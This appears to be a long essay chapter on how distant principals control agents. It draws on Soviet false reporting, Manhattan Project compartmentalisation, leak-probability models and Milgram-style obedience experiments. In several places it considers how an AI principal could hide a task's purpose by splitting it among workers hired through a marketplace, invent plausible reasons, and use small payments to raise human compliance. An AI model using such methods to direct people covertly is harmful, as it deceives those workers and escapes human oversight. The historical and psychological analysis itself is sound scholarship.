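Russians called invented output *pripiski*, or add-ons. During the Cold War, Western scholars knew about it mostly from emigrants and a censored press. In *Forging Success* (2010), the economic historian Mark Harrison used two sets of records from the Soviet archives. The first comes from a crackdown under a secret decree of July 1946, which condemned false reporting as a crime against the state. There were 160 trials between that October and the next June, and officials summarized 59 of them for Moscow. The second comes from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Its files hold 101 complaints of false reporting from 1943 to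 1962, and it upheld 88 of them.

The frauds were large, averaging 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. Yet managers rarely claimed to have beaten the plan by much. In 16 party cases where the claim is known, the lowest was 100 percent and the median was 100.9 percent, as one would expect from the ratchet effect. The table groups the party cases by how the manager covered the shortfall.

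| Method | Cases | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly using hidden reserves | 5 | 3% |
| Counting next month's output early | 21 | 7% |
| Inventing output or passing off bad goods | 15 | 17% |
| Joint schemes between seller and buyer | 23 | 18% |
| Too little detail to classify | 31 | 8% |

Some cases appear in two rows, and the averages rest on between one and twelve cases each.

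Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported tanks as finished before it had built them. It reported meeting its August 1943 plan on the last day of the month, but did not finish the August tanks until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's tanks to build. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up quietly by 5 October. The director reported 100.3 percent of the plan on 2 October, but the factory did not finish the tanks until 15 October. Meanwhile the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew that the factory had not earned the prize, and their grumbling probably exposed the fraud.

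Joint schemes were nearly all rural. In November 1960 officials in Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, had local farms sell the state 2,000 tons of potatoes on paper, at 340 rubles a ton, for delivery in spring. In spring there were no potatoes to deliver, so the farms bought them back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. This let the farms meet their sales plan and the state buyer meet its trading plan, but the farms lost 720,000 rubles and workers in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes. In another district, officials sent farm representatives to buy butter and other dairy products from shops in Moscow and Leningrad, then delivered the goods to the state as new produce.

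### Why a lie needed company

A factory's managers notice at once when only half their steel arrives, and the factory will miss its own target unless somebody helps, so a supplier who lied about deliveries needed the buyer to stay quiet. He usually needed his superiors' cooperation too, but they were easier to persuade because the local party secretary also had to report success to Moscow. The party cases involved five guilty people on average, the joint schemes more than twelve, and the largest case 76.

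Harrison suggests that rings of three to five people were the hardest to catch because they had enough members to back up a story but few enough to hold together. He infers this from how few such rings came to trial. The evidence is thin, because the shortage of rings this size is much smaller in the party files, and there may have been few such rings to catch.

Nobody knows how much fraud went undetected. Harrison roughly estimates that the authorities in Moscow heard of about one minor falsification in a thousand, but his estimate relies on a ratio of small to large offences borrowed from surveys of scientific misconduct. Detection often depended on a complaint from an insider. Colleagues and bosses commonly retaliated against insiders who complained, and the authorities did little to protect them.

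Punishment was severe during the crackdown but usually light at other times. Courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people prosecuted in the crackdown and sentenced four of them to death. They also punished collusion, adding roughly a year to the ringleader's sentence for each extra accomplice. Outside such campaigns, four out of five party cases ended in a reassignment, a reprimand or no penalty, and the severity of the penalty had no measurable relation to the size of the fraud.

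Leniency made some sense, because trained managers were scarce and the plan itself might be impossible. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption, which would have required deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million in a few years. The party secretary of Riazan province promised to lead the way. Farms there slaughtered their herds, and officials counted the same meat several times as it passed between provinces. By October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. Harrison argues that honest fulfilment would have been worse, because farms would have had to kill even more animals. In this case, the control loss that Williamson treated as waste protected people from a bad order.

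### Cotton that nobody picked

The largest known case covered a whole republic, Soviet Uzbekistan, where Sharaf Rashidov led the Communist Party from 1959 until his death in 1983. The republic was the main supplier of Soviet cotton, and from the late 1970s planners wanted six million tons of raw cotton from it every year. Rashidov's standing in Moscow depended on delivering that amount.

According to the investigators, farm chairmen reported cotton that did not exist, and the ginning plants that bought the crop for the state issued receipts and paid for it. The plants wrote off some of the missing cotton as waste. Some textile mills in Russia took bribes to sign for more cotton than the wagons delivered. District and regional Party secretaries protected the arrangement and took a share.

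*Up Against the "Mafia"*, a profile of the investigator Telman Gdlian, describes one harvest after Rashidov's death. Rashidov's successor, Inamjon Usmankhodzhayev, had pledged to deliver the six million tons in his memory, and ordered the head of the republic's government to add 240,000 tons to the reported total. Officials at other levels padded the figures too, and nearly a million tons of that year's reported crop, about one ton in six, did not exist. Officials embezzled the quarter of a billion rubles that the state had paid for those tons. Usmankhodzhayev had taken office as a reformer, but by October 1988 he was reportedly in custody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told*.

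The padding itself is not in serious doubt, but the totals are much less certain. Time's *The Missing Uzbek Billions*, citing Pravda and other publications, put the embezzlement at $6.5 billion during the 1970s and early 1980s. At the official exchange rate, that was about 4 billion rubles. Stealing that much at a quarter of a billion rubles a year would have taken sixteen years, so the figure probably includes other thefts or is too high. Many of the numbers also come from prosecutors with a political task. *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) cites a historian who saw the affair as a demonstration by Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, meant to tighten Moscow's grip on local politics. In independent Uzbekistan, officials recast the investigation as persecution and Rashidov as a national hero.

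### What secrecy cost

Soviet leaders also limited what each official could know. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* (2023) describes a bureaucracy in which nobody had a right to information, and officials had access to it only while a superior agreed that they needed it. Between 1930 and 1941, the central government and its main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees and published 3,990 of them.

Clerks had to register every secret document to a named person from its creation until somebody burned or archived it. The registers were secret too, so clerks had to register them as well. When one office of the Lithuanian KGB, the security police, changed hands in 1965, it had 2,600 pages of correspondence ledgers and 1,400 pages of documents in its files.

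Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, estimated the burden from that agency's archive, which has an unusually detailed digital catalogue. He excluded the operational case files and used catalogue keywords to identify the subjects of the remaining 3,434 management files. Of the 1,003 opened between 1954 and 1982, 34 percent dealt with tracking secret paper, followed by police work at 20 percent. In 2010, by comparison, the three American departments that classify the most information spent 3.1 percent of the direct costs of the relevant activities on protecting it.

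The estimate of a third could be too low, because the KGB probably burned many of its ledgers. It could also be too high for the Soviet state as a whole, since a ministry of light industry surely had fewer secrets than the KGB. A share of archived files is also not the same as a share of working hours. The American figure measures money rather than files and is decades apart from the Soviet one, so comparing them supports little more than the conclusion that the Soviet burden was unusually heavy. Harrison acknowledges most of these limits. Asif Siddiqi's *The materiality of secrets* (2023) reaches a similar view of the paperwork, calling it a "parasitic bureaucracy".

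Fear slowed decisions further. In 1947 Stalin introduced long prison terms for accidentally disclosing a state secret. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison, 2017) explains that the location of every labour camp was such a secret, so a camp commandant could not legally tell a supplier where to send food or tell the state bank whose account he was using. Some officials could go to prison for breaking rules they lacked the clearance to read. Commandants wrote to their superiors to share the blame, and the superiors formed working groups, but years passed without anyone approving a solution. The camps kept running because everybody found ways around the law.

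Secrecy rules also gave agents a respectable reason to withhold information from people who needed it, including their principal. In 1948 the Interior Ministry refused to tell the Finance Ministry how many prisoners and guards it had to budget for. Arms manufacturers withheld production costs from the defence ministry, which was supposed to pay them cost plus a fixed margin, and civilian ministries hid illegal bonus funds from auditors by marking them secret. When Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to know in the 1980s how much the country spent on defence, nobody could tell him.

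But they did prevent leaks. The state kept famines, mass executions and whole cities out of publications for decades, and Harrison thinks its leaders knowingly gave up some ability to govern in return for safety from their own public. He also argues that a little secrecy makes a state more capable. Åslund (2023), reviewing *Secret Leviathan*, doubts this, noting that the Nordic countries have had very open governments since the eighteenth century and are among the most capable in the world.

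### What got done anyway

Despite widespread false reporting, the Soviet Union raised its steel output from about 4 million tons in 1928 to about 18 million in 1940. It built far more tanks than Germany in 1942 and 1943, and tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The human toll was enormous, and spies had supplied much of the bomb's design, but these results are evidence that long chains of dishonest agents can still accomplish a lot.

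The kind of task explains much of this. Stalin wanted a few things very badly, and in 1945 he put Lavrentii Beria, his police chief, in charge of the bomb. A test shows whether a bomb works, and an army soon finds out whether it has received its tanks. Nearly all the wartime frauds in the party files resemble the one at factory no. 255, where the managers lied about the date but the tanks existed.

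Meat, potatoes and housing came from thousands of scattered producers and went to people who could not refuse them. In 1960 city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster or heating, and some had no roof. Close attention from senior leaders did not by itself prevent false reporting. Khrushchev took a close interest in Riazan's meat production, but he had publicly endorsed the region's promises, which gave officials more reason to hide their failure from him.

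### Instruments and captured inspectors

Cheap instruments would have caught some of these frauds. A photograph would have shown that a building had no roof, a counter at the factory gate that the tanks were late, and a weighbridge that there were no potatoes. Catching the butter fraud would have required tracing each crate back to the shop, because the butter was real and weighed what the officials said. Comparing the seller's books with the buyer's would not have exposed the Ovruch scheme, because the two sets agreed. An AI system could compare millions of such records at little cost, but to detect a scheme like that it would need at least one figure that neither party controlled, such as fuel use or the stock on sale in the shops.

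Better data would also have helped only if officials had wanted it. Facts and Details' *COTTON IN UZBEKISTAN* claims that satellite pictures of empty fields exposed the cotton fraud, but this is a popular account, and the timing of the exposure fits Andropov's campaign at least as well. In the Riazan affair, the party control commission admitted in 1961 that it had received warnings about false farm reports and had neither collated them nor told the party's leaders. Residents of the unfinished flats had complained loudly, but the provincial party defended the people responsible.

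Many inspectors colluded with the people they were supposed to check. The party secretary who should have reported the tank factory helped it to catch up. When farms needed cash for the butter, the local agricultural inspectorate advised their accountants not to interfere. In 1988 a court convicted Yuri Churbanov, Leonid Brezhnev's son-in-law and a former first deputy interior minister, of taking bribes from Uzbek officials. Tirole modelled this kind of collusion. Soviet local inspectors were especially exposed to it because they lived among the people they checked and often answered to the same party secretary. An AI principal could choose a stranger at random for each inspection and send a second inspector without telling the first. That would make lasting collusion harder to arrange, though a stranger paid for one afternoon may have little reason to refuse a bribe.

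## The Manhattan Project: a workforce that did not know its purpose

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs while keeping its purpose from nearly everyone who worked on it. It is probably the most encouraging case on record for a principal who hopes to use unwitting agents. Secrecy had slowed Soviet officials and hidden information from their own leaders, but this project went from paper plans to a working bomb in under three years. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge in 1942. The three main sites were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated the explosive kind of uranium; Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium; and Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the bombs.

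### Half a million workers

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took his figures from a once-secret personnel report in the project's official history. The workforce peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. Because turnover was high, contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of these came before the atomic bombings in August 1945, though some people may have been hired twice.

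Very few of the project's workers knew about the bomb. Life magazine estimated in 1945 that a few dozen people understood the full meaning of the project and that perhaps a thousand others knew it involved atoms, according to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* The estimate of a few dozen is surely too low, because Los Alamos explained the bomb to its physicists when they arrived. But even if 5,000 people had known, they would have been only about one percent of the workforce.

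At Oak Ridge, the Y-12 plant separated uranium in electromagnetic machines called calutrons. At Berkeley, where physicists developed the method, only people with doctorates had run the equivalent equipment. Labour was short in Tennessee, so the plant hired young women, many straight from high school, to sit at panels and turn knobs to maximize the output. Supervisors told them only that the product was a kind of catalyst and that it mattered greatly to the war effort, according to a site history from the Y-12 National Security Complex. The women were extremely good at the job, and the Department of Energy recounts a contest in which they beat a group of scientists. When something went wrong, the women called a supervisor, while the scientists kept adjusting the dials and looking for the cause.

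They could do this without knowing the purpose because the panel showed them whether they were succeeding. Some had mixed feelings when they learned what it was. Ruth Hiddleston, whose interview the National Park Service quotes, did not like the idea that she had played a part in the bombing, but thought somebody had to do it.

### Who could know what

Groves called his method compartmentalization. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, its two basic rules were that people could have information only if they needed it for their work, and only as much of it as the work required. Staff were to work in small teams and not discuss or inspect other teams' work. Henry Smyth, a physicist, joked that because he ran two divisions, the rules forbade him to talk to himself.

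The Army applied the same idea to objects. It divided plant blueprints so that nobody could infer much from one piece, told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. Laboratories needed written agreements to exchange results. The June 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos named who could talk to each other and which subjects they had to avoid.

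Groves enforced all this through his own security division, which had eleven branch offices around the country. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. Some calutron operators noticed that colleagues who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs.

Even in Congress, most of those who voted to fund the project didn't know what it was for. It at first drew on general army funds, but in 1944 it needed at least $600 million for the coming year. Officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who got the money approved without explaining its purpose to their colleagues. In early 1945, Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had heard rumours of waste, threatened to object. That May, he and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee toured Oak Ridge and came back satisfied.

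### Delay, and a danger at Oak Ridge

Many scientists hated these rules. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to work on the chain reaction, told Congress after the war that without compartmentalization the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. In his account, nobody realized in time that the plants could separate enough uranium, because the relevant facts were split between compartments. Szilard was a bitter critic of Groves, and his claim about what would have happened is hard to check. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the policy made him work with "three hands tied behind your back". Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them from getting involved in other people's problems.

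Los Alamos was a partial exception. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves had planned a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, stressed that the scientists needed to talk freely to one another. The laboratory stayed civilian and held regular colloquia, where scientists discussed work from across the site.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes what happened when the Army explained too little. Staff at Oak Ridge kept making mistakes in measuring their uranium, so Emilio Segrè of Los Alamos visited over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling around a large bottle of uranium solution and learned that they meant to handle purified uranium the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold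 that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. A far smaller amount in water could therefore start a chain reaction and kill the people near it.

Feynman inspected the plant and found it worse than Segrè had thought, with boxes of uranium piled on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not obey the rules unless they understood them. As Oppenheimer had instructed, he added that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and gave in. Oak Ridge engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

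Feynman also took over a group of young soldiers who ran punched-card calculating machines at Los Alamos. They had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine in three months, working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. Feynman attributes the whole improvement to the explanation, but he had also just replaced a supervisor who was too absorbed in playing with the machines to manage anybody, so the change of boss probably helped. He told both stories decades later and clearly enjoyed telling them, so he may have embellished them.

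The calutron operators did not need to know the purpose of their work because someone else had already worked out what could go wrong and given them a dial that showed it. The staff handling the uranium solution, however, faced a danger that nobody at the plant had foreseen, and they could not have reported it because they did not know it was dangerous.

### Loose talk, newspapers and spies

Secrets often leaked from the project. Citing the official history, the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 investigations of leaks, about 100 of suspected espionage, and about 200 of suspected sabotage. That is roughly one leak case for every 300 to 400 hires. Most leaks involved careless talk, and the person responsible usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. In one case, Protestant ministers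 in the South had been preaching that the devastating energy in uranium-235 was small compared with the power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

Newspapers were a bigger worry. From June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy, uranium and related subjects, but it could not punish them. Later that year a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and Tennessee papers quoted a general on a secret weapon at Oak Ridge that might end the war. In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013), Wellerstein ranks a leak by John Raper of the Cleveland Press as the worst. Raper came across Los Alamos on holiday, and in March 1944 he published its location, its approximate size and Oppenheimer's name, along with a rumour about a beam that stopped aircraft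 engines. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

The public did not learn from any of this that the United States was building an atomic bomb, and project security never found evidence of German or Japanese spying. Wellerstein thinks luck played a large part, since an attentive enemy could have worked out the secret from the available information.

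The Soviet Union did put the pieces together, with help from people inside the project. Army and FBI agents broke up Soviet contacts at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories but missed the more important ones at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team there, passed on much of the technical knowledge of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he arrived, volunteered information in 1944, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of bomb parts. The project's official history recorded the espionage as stopped, as the Federation of American Scientists later pointed out. British authorities did not arrest Fuchs until 1950, and American prosecutors never charged Hall.

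Fuchs and Hall were valuable to the Soviets because Los Alamos let its physicists know so much. Stricter compartmentalization would have given them less to pass on, but it would also have slowed work on the bomb. The American public learned nothing from their disclosures because the Soviet government had its own reasons to keep quiet. A principal may therefore lose its secret to a rival years before anyone else hears of it.

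### How likely a secret is to come out

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He hoped to counter anti-science beliefs by showing how soon a large cover-up would fail, and he applied his model to four supposed ones: faked moon landings, a climate change hoax, hidden dangers of vaccines and a suppressed cure for cancer. In his model, N people know the secret, each has a probability p of revealing it in any year, and one disclosure is enough to expose it. The rate of exposure φ and the chance L that the secret has come out after t years are

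φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest value, about 4.09 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave 245 in a million.

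If 125,000 people had known about the bomb for three years, the lower value of p would give a φ of about 0.40, so L would be 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70 percent. The table shows how much L depends on the number of people who know.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in three years, p = 4.09 in a million | Same, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 70% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 3.6% |

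In PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016), a reader pointed out that the formula fails when the number of conspirators changes over time. Some of Grimes's curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, although a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this, and his results for groups of constant size did not change. The model still gives even a million people who are certain to talk a 37 percent chance of keeping the secret for a year, because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Using N × p as the rate instead would raise the 70 percent to 78 percent and make little difference for small groups.

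A more serious difficulty is deciding who counts as knowing. Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, but acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 3,000 did, p would be about ten times as high. The 1.2 percent in the table is therefore misleading, because it combines his lower value with a count of only those who knew. The FBI value is less affected by this problem, and under it a thousand people would have roughly even odds of keeping the secret for three years. We can't determine which value is better from one project that kept its secret from the public.

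Grimes also used only secrets that had come out, so p is too high if many others stayed secret. All three involved wrongdoing, and insiders exposed them because they objected to it. A calutron operator who believed she was helping to win the war had no such motive. The model also treats each person's decision as independent, but people in the same laboratory share loyalties, rumours and fears, and one event may make them all more willing to talk.

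The spies allow a rough check. Three people at Los Alamos gave the secret away in about two and a half years. If 1,000 to 3,000 people knew it, the rate was 400 to 1,200 disclosures per million people per year, higher than even the FBI value. The public still did not find out, so the assumption that one leak exposes everything was wrong in this case.

### Reasons to accept not knowing

Security officers could not tell most workers what the secrecy protected, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Nearly everyone knew this was war work, and many feared that Germany would win. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and learned only that it was secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*. He could take the job anyway because he knew roughly who wanted the work done and why.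 The employer was the United States government or a well-known firm such as Du Pont, and both were acting lawfully. An AI system that hires strangers through an online marketplace can divide a job just as finely, but those workers have much less reason to assume that the hidden purpose is good.

The pay was good enough that only 2 percent of the construction workers who resigned from Hanford complained about it. They had many other complaints, including illness, working conditions and housing, and about a fifth of the construction workforce left each month. Groves could tolerate this turnover because the people who left knew so little.

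The sites were also remote, and fences surrounded Los Alamos and the Oak Ridge plants. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, but even there the isolation was incomplete. Feynman discovered that workmen who lived outside had cut a hole in the fence to avoid walking to the gate.

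## Obedience experiments with distant, indirect and artificial authorities

The calutron operators at Oak Ridge took orders from supervisors in the same building, for wages, in wartime, without knowing what they were making. Any of these conditions could explain why they obeyed. Historians cannot rerun events with one condition changed, but psychologists can do something similar in a laboratory. Stanley Milgram made the best-known attempt at Yale University between August 1961 and May 1962. He told people to hurt a stranger and changed one detail of the situation after another.

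### Milgram's laboratory

Milgram advertised a study of memory and paid volunteers $4.50, which they could keep whatever they did. An experimenter in a lab coat asked each volunteer to act as "teacher" and test a "learner" in the next room on pairs of words. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of thirty switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he grunted, demanded at 150 volts to be let out, later screamed, and finally stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, beginning with a polite request to continue and ending with a statement that he had no choice. Milgram counted a teacher as fully obedient if he reached 450 volts.

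In the ordinary version of Milgram's experiment, 25 of 40 participants continued to the maximum shock. This is the best-known result, but Milgram ran 23 versions, and several are more informative about a principal who is somewhere else. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against the handwritten summary sheets in Yale's archive. The table gives their counts for the most relevant versions.

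| Version | Fully obedient | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves, with contact by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Experimenter leaves another "volunteer" in charge | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Participant reads the questions, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
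| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The fellow teachers and the other "volunteer" were actors too.

### When the experimenter left the room

In the telephone version, the experimenter explained the task in person, then left and gave further orders by telephone. Full obedience fell by almost two thirds. Milgram's book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) adds that several participants assured the experimenter over the phone that they were raising the voltage as instructed, while repeatedly pressing the lowest switch. Boston's housing clerks had dealt with an unwelcome rule in much the same way. Milgram also found that when participants defied the experimenter by telephone, he could often get them to continue by returning to the room.

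Recorded instructions seem to have produced slightly more obedience than the telephone, but a difference of six people between two groups of forty could easily be chance. The drop from 25 to 9 is much too large to be chance.

A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. Dolinski and Grzyb assigned 160 people in Poland to four conditions, with the experimenter and the learner each either beside the participant or elsewhere. For ethical reasons, they stopped everyone at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that 69 of 80 people (86 percent) pressed all ten switches with the experimenter in the room, and 59 of 80 (74 percent) did with him in another room. In Milgram's laboratory, the fall was 40 percentage points. The short procedure probably understates the effect of distance, because it ends at about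 the point where Milgram's learner first demanded his release and so misses everyone who would have stopped later.

When Milgram's experimenter gave orders by telephone, participants could fake obedience because he could not see the switches. An AI system that read the machine's log would have detected this immediately, but detection would not necessarily have made them obey. To get them to press the switches, Milgram's experimenter usually had to return to the room.

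### Assistants and messengers

Distance from the victim, by contrast, increases obedience. When Milgram's participants only read out the questions while an actor beside them pressed the switches, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Fewer quit than in any other version in which continuing meant obeying the experimenter, even though the participants could hear the screams and knew the experiment could not continue without a reader.

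In 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann tested obedience in a short chain of command. They assigned Australian students either to pass on the experimenter's orders or to carry them out by pressing the shock switches. Of those who passed orders on, 54 percent continued to the highest voltage, compared with 28 percent of those who pressed the switches. The difference held for both sexes, at 68 against 40 percent among men and 40 against 16 percent among women.

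People seem to find it easier to relay a harmful order than to execute it, which could help a principal who works through intermediaries, but each intermediary is also one more person who can refuse. If a real messenger had directed a real executant, and each had decided independently at the rates Kilham and Mann observed, both would have gone to the end in about 15 percent of pairs (0.54 × 0.28). Removing the messenger would nearly double that, assuming the executant obeyed the experimenter just as readily. A longer chain therefore makes sense for a principal only if the extra links serve another purpose, such as hiding where the order came from.

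In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues investigated why messengers comply so readily. Participants could send painful shocks to another person for money, as the commander, the intermediary or the person who pressed the button. Brain scans showed less activity in regions associated with empathy when participants watched the shock as commanders or intermediaries than when they had delivered it themselves. Commanders and intermediaries did not differ, so passing on someone else's decision seemed to dull the response about as much as making the decision and having someone else carry it out. However, brain activity is only an indirect sign of what people feel, and commanders in this experiment were free to decide against the shock.

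### Eight factors

Milgram designed his versions one at a time, as ideas occurred to him, and most had only 20 or 40 participants. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 pooled participants, 323, or 43.6 percent, obeyed fully. Haslam and colleagues coded each version for 14 features and used logistic regression, which separates the influence of several features on a yes-or-no outcome, to find which ones affected obedience.

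Eight factors were associated with how many people obeyed in Milgram's experiments. More people obeyed when the experimenter gave explicit orders and when their own part in the harm was indirect. Fewer obeyed when the experimenter was away, when two experimenters disagreed, when fellow teachers refused, when the learner was physically closer, and when the learner was a friend or relative. The eighth factor, the experimenter's legitimacy, had the opposite of the expected effect: obedience was somewhat higher under a fellow volunteer than under a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this result comes from overlap among their codes, and they may well be right, since only two versions of the experiment put a fellow volunteer in charge and the experimenter was away in both. The prestige of the setting made no detectable difference. In a dingy office in the industrial town of Bridgeport,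 with no visible link to Yale, 19 of 40 people still gave the highest shock.

In the regression, removing the experimenter cuts the odds of full obedience by about two thirds, and giving the participant an indirect role multiplies them by about nine. Milgram never combined an absent experimenter with a participant who merely assists, which is the case most relevant to a distant principal. If the two effects combine as the model assumes, about 80 percent of people in that position would obey. This is a rough guess, because all the model's data on indirect roles come from one group of 40 people.

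The strongest influence was whether the experimenter said exactly what he wanted. When participants chose the voltage themselves, 39 of 40 stopped short of the maximum. When two actors pushed for higher shocks but participants could still choose, only 7 of 40 reached it. The officials who "worked towards the Führer" went further than their orders, but they knew what Hitler wanted and expected to gain by it. Strangers with no such motive did very little harm without specific instructions. A principal who wants something harmful from strangers therefore has to give them explicit instructions, which they can read, keep and show to the police.

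### Did they believe it?

Gina Perry, who co-wrote the pooled analysis, had earlier gone through Milgram's archive and interviewed former participants for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012). On the tapes, the experimenter often went well beyond his four phrases and argued with people who wanted to stop. Many participants had also suspected a trick, and only about 56 percent said in Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire that they had fully believed the learner was receiving painful shocks. In a later analysis of the archive, Perry and her colleagues found that the people who believed it were more likely to stop. The 62.5 percent figure therefore probably overestimates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request.

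The differences in obedience between versions are more reliable than the rate in any single version, provided that participants were about equally suspicious in all of them. We can't be sure they were, because Milgram's notes suggest that participants found some versions hard to take seriously.

Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, removed the doubt about whether the shocks were real by using real ones. Caspar recruited 180 volunteers in pairs, who took turns giving and receiving shocks. The person giving them sat alone in a room, heard recorded orders through headphones and saw the other's hand on a screen. Out of 96 orders, 64 were to give a shock, which was painful but mild and made the hand visibly twitch. The experimenter was never in the room, so the setup is closer to remote command than most of Milgram's.

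Some volunteers also had a round in which they could choose freely whether to give shocks. Most of them did, on about 32 percent of occasions on average. When ordered to shock, volunteers did so 68 percent of the time. They disobeyed much less when they were given a reason for the study. Half were told that it was checking the muscle activity involved in pressing buttons, and they disobeyed 20 percent of the orders to shock. Those given no reason disobeyed 43 percent. Money had a similar effect. The disobedience rate was 25 percent with a payment of five euro cents per shock and 45 percent without it. Obeying all 64 orders earned a paid volunteer €3.20.

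An AI system could easily supply both from a distance, by inventing a plausible reason for each task and making small payments. However, Caspar's volunteers had agreed to receive the same shocks themselves, and 17 of the 70 who said they had not deliberately disobeyed explained that the pain was tolerable. They might have wanted a better reason and more than five cents to do something worse.

The rate of refusal also varied greatly between designs. In this experiment, 108 people said they had deliberately disobeyed. In Caspar's earlier studies, with broadly similar equipment, only 27 of about 800 had. A percentage from one of these laboratories is therefore not a sound basis for a forecast about an organization.

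### Loyalty, embarrassment and the face-to-face order

Psychologists still disagree about why people went on. Milgram thought they entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter and felt little responsibility. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam instead proposed "engaged followership", in which participants continued because they believed in science and wanted the study to succeed. Their best evidence is that participants usually continued when the experimenter prompted them politely, but always refused when given the only outright command, that they had no choice.

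*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) defends Milgram's account and lists several objections to its rival. Telling people they had no choice broke the experimenter's promise that they could leave, which is reason enough to rebel. People who were happily helping science should not have needed so much urging. And in a Polish experiment reported in *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025), people obeyed as often when the memory test was presented as commercial market research as when they thought it was for science. Caspar also found no relation between obedience and how closely volunteers identified with the experimenter. However, 31 of the 70 who said they had not deliberately disobeyed gave the good of the research as a reason, so people do seem to want a purpose, even if it need not be a noble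 one.

Another explanation in the same review is that people dreaded defying the experimenter to his face. An average of 11 percent went to the end in the versions where a participant could stop without starting an argument, compared with 55 percent where stopping meant a direct clash. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 faced a similar embarrassment in front of their comrades. If embarrassment accounts for much of the obedience Milgram saw, a principal that exists only as text on a phone lacks one of the main things that made his experimenter effective, because a person can simply stop answering.

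An employer has other means of pressure that a laboratory cannot reproduce. Milgram's participants had already been paid and would never see the experimenter again. Someone who has worked for a firm for five years has a salary to lose and may have grown used to orders that gradually got worse. But they also have time to think and colleagues to talk to. In Milgram's laboratory, full obedience fell to 10 percent when two colleagues refused. Long employment could therefore make people more compliant or less, and an hour-long experiment with a stranger cannot show which is more likely.

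### Robots and AI supervisors

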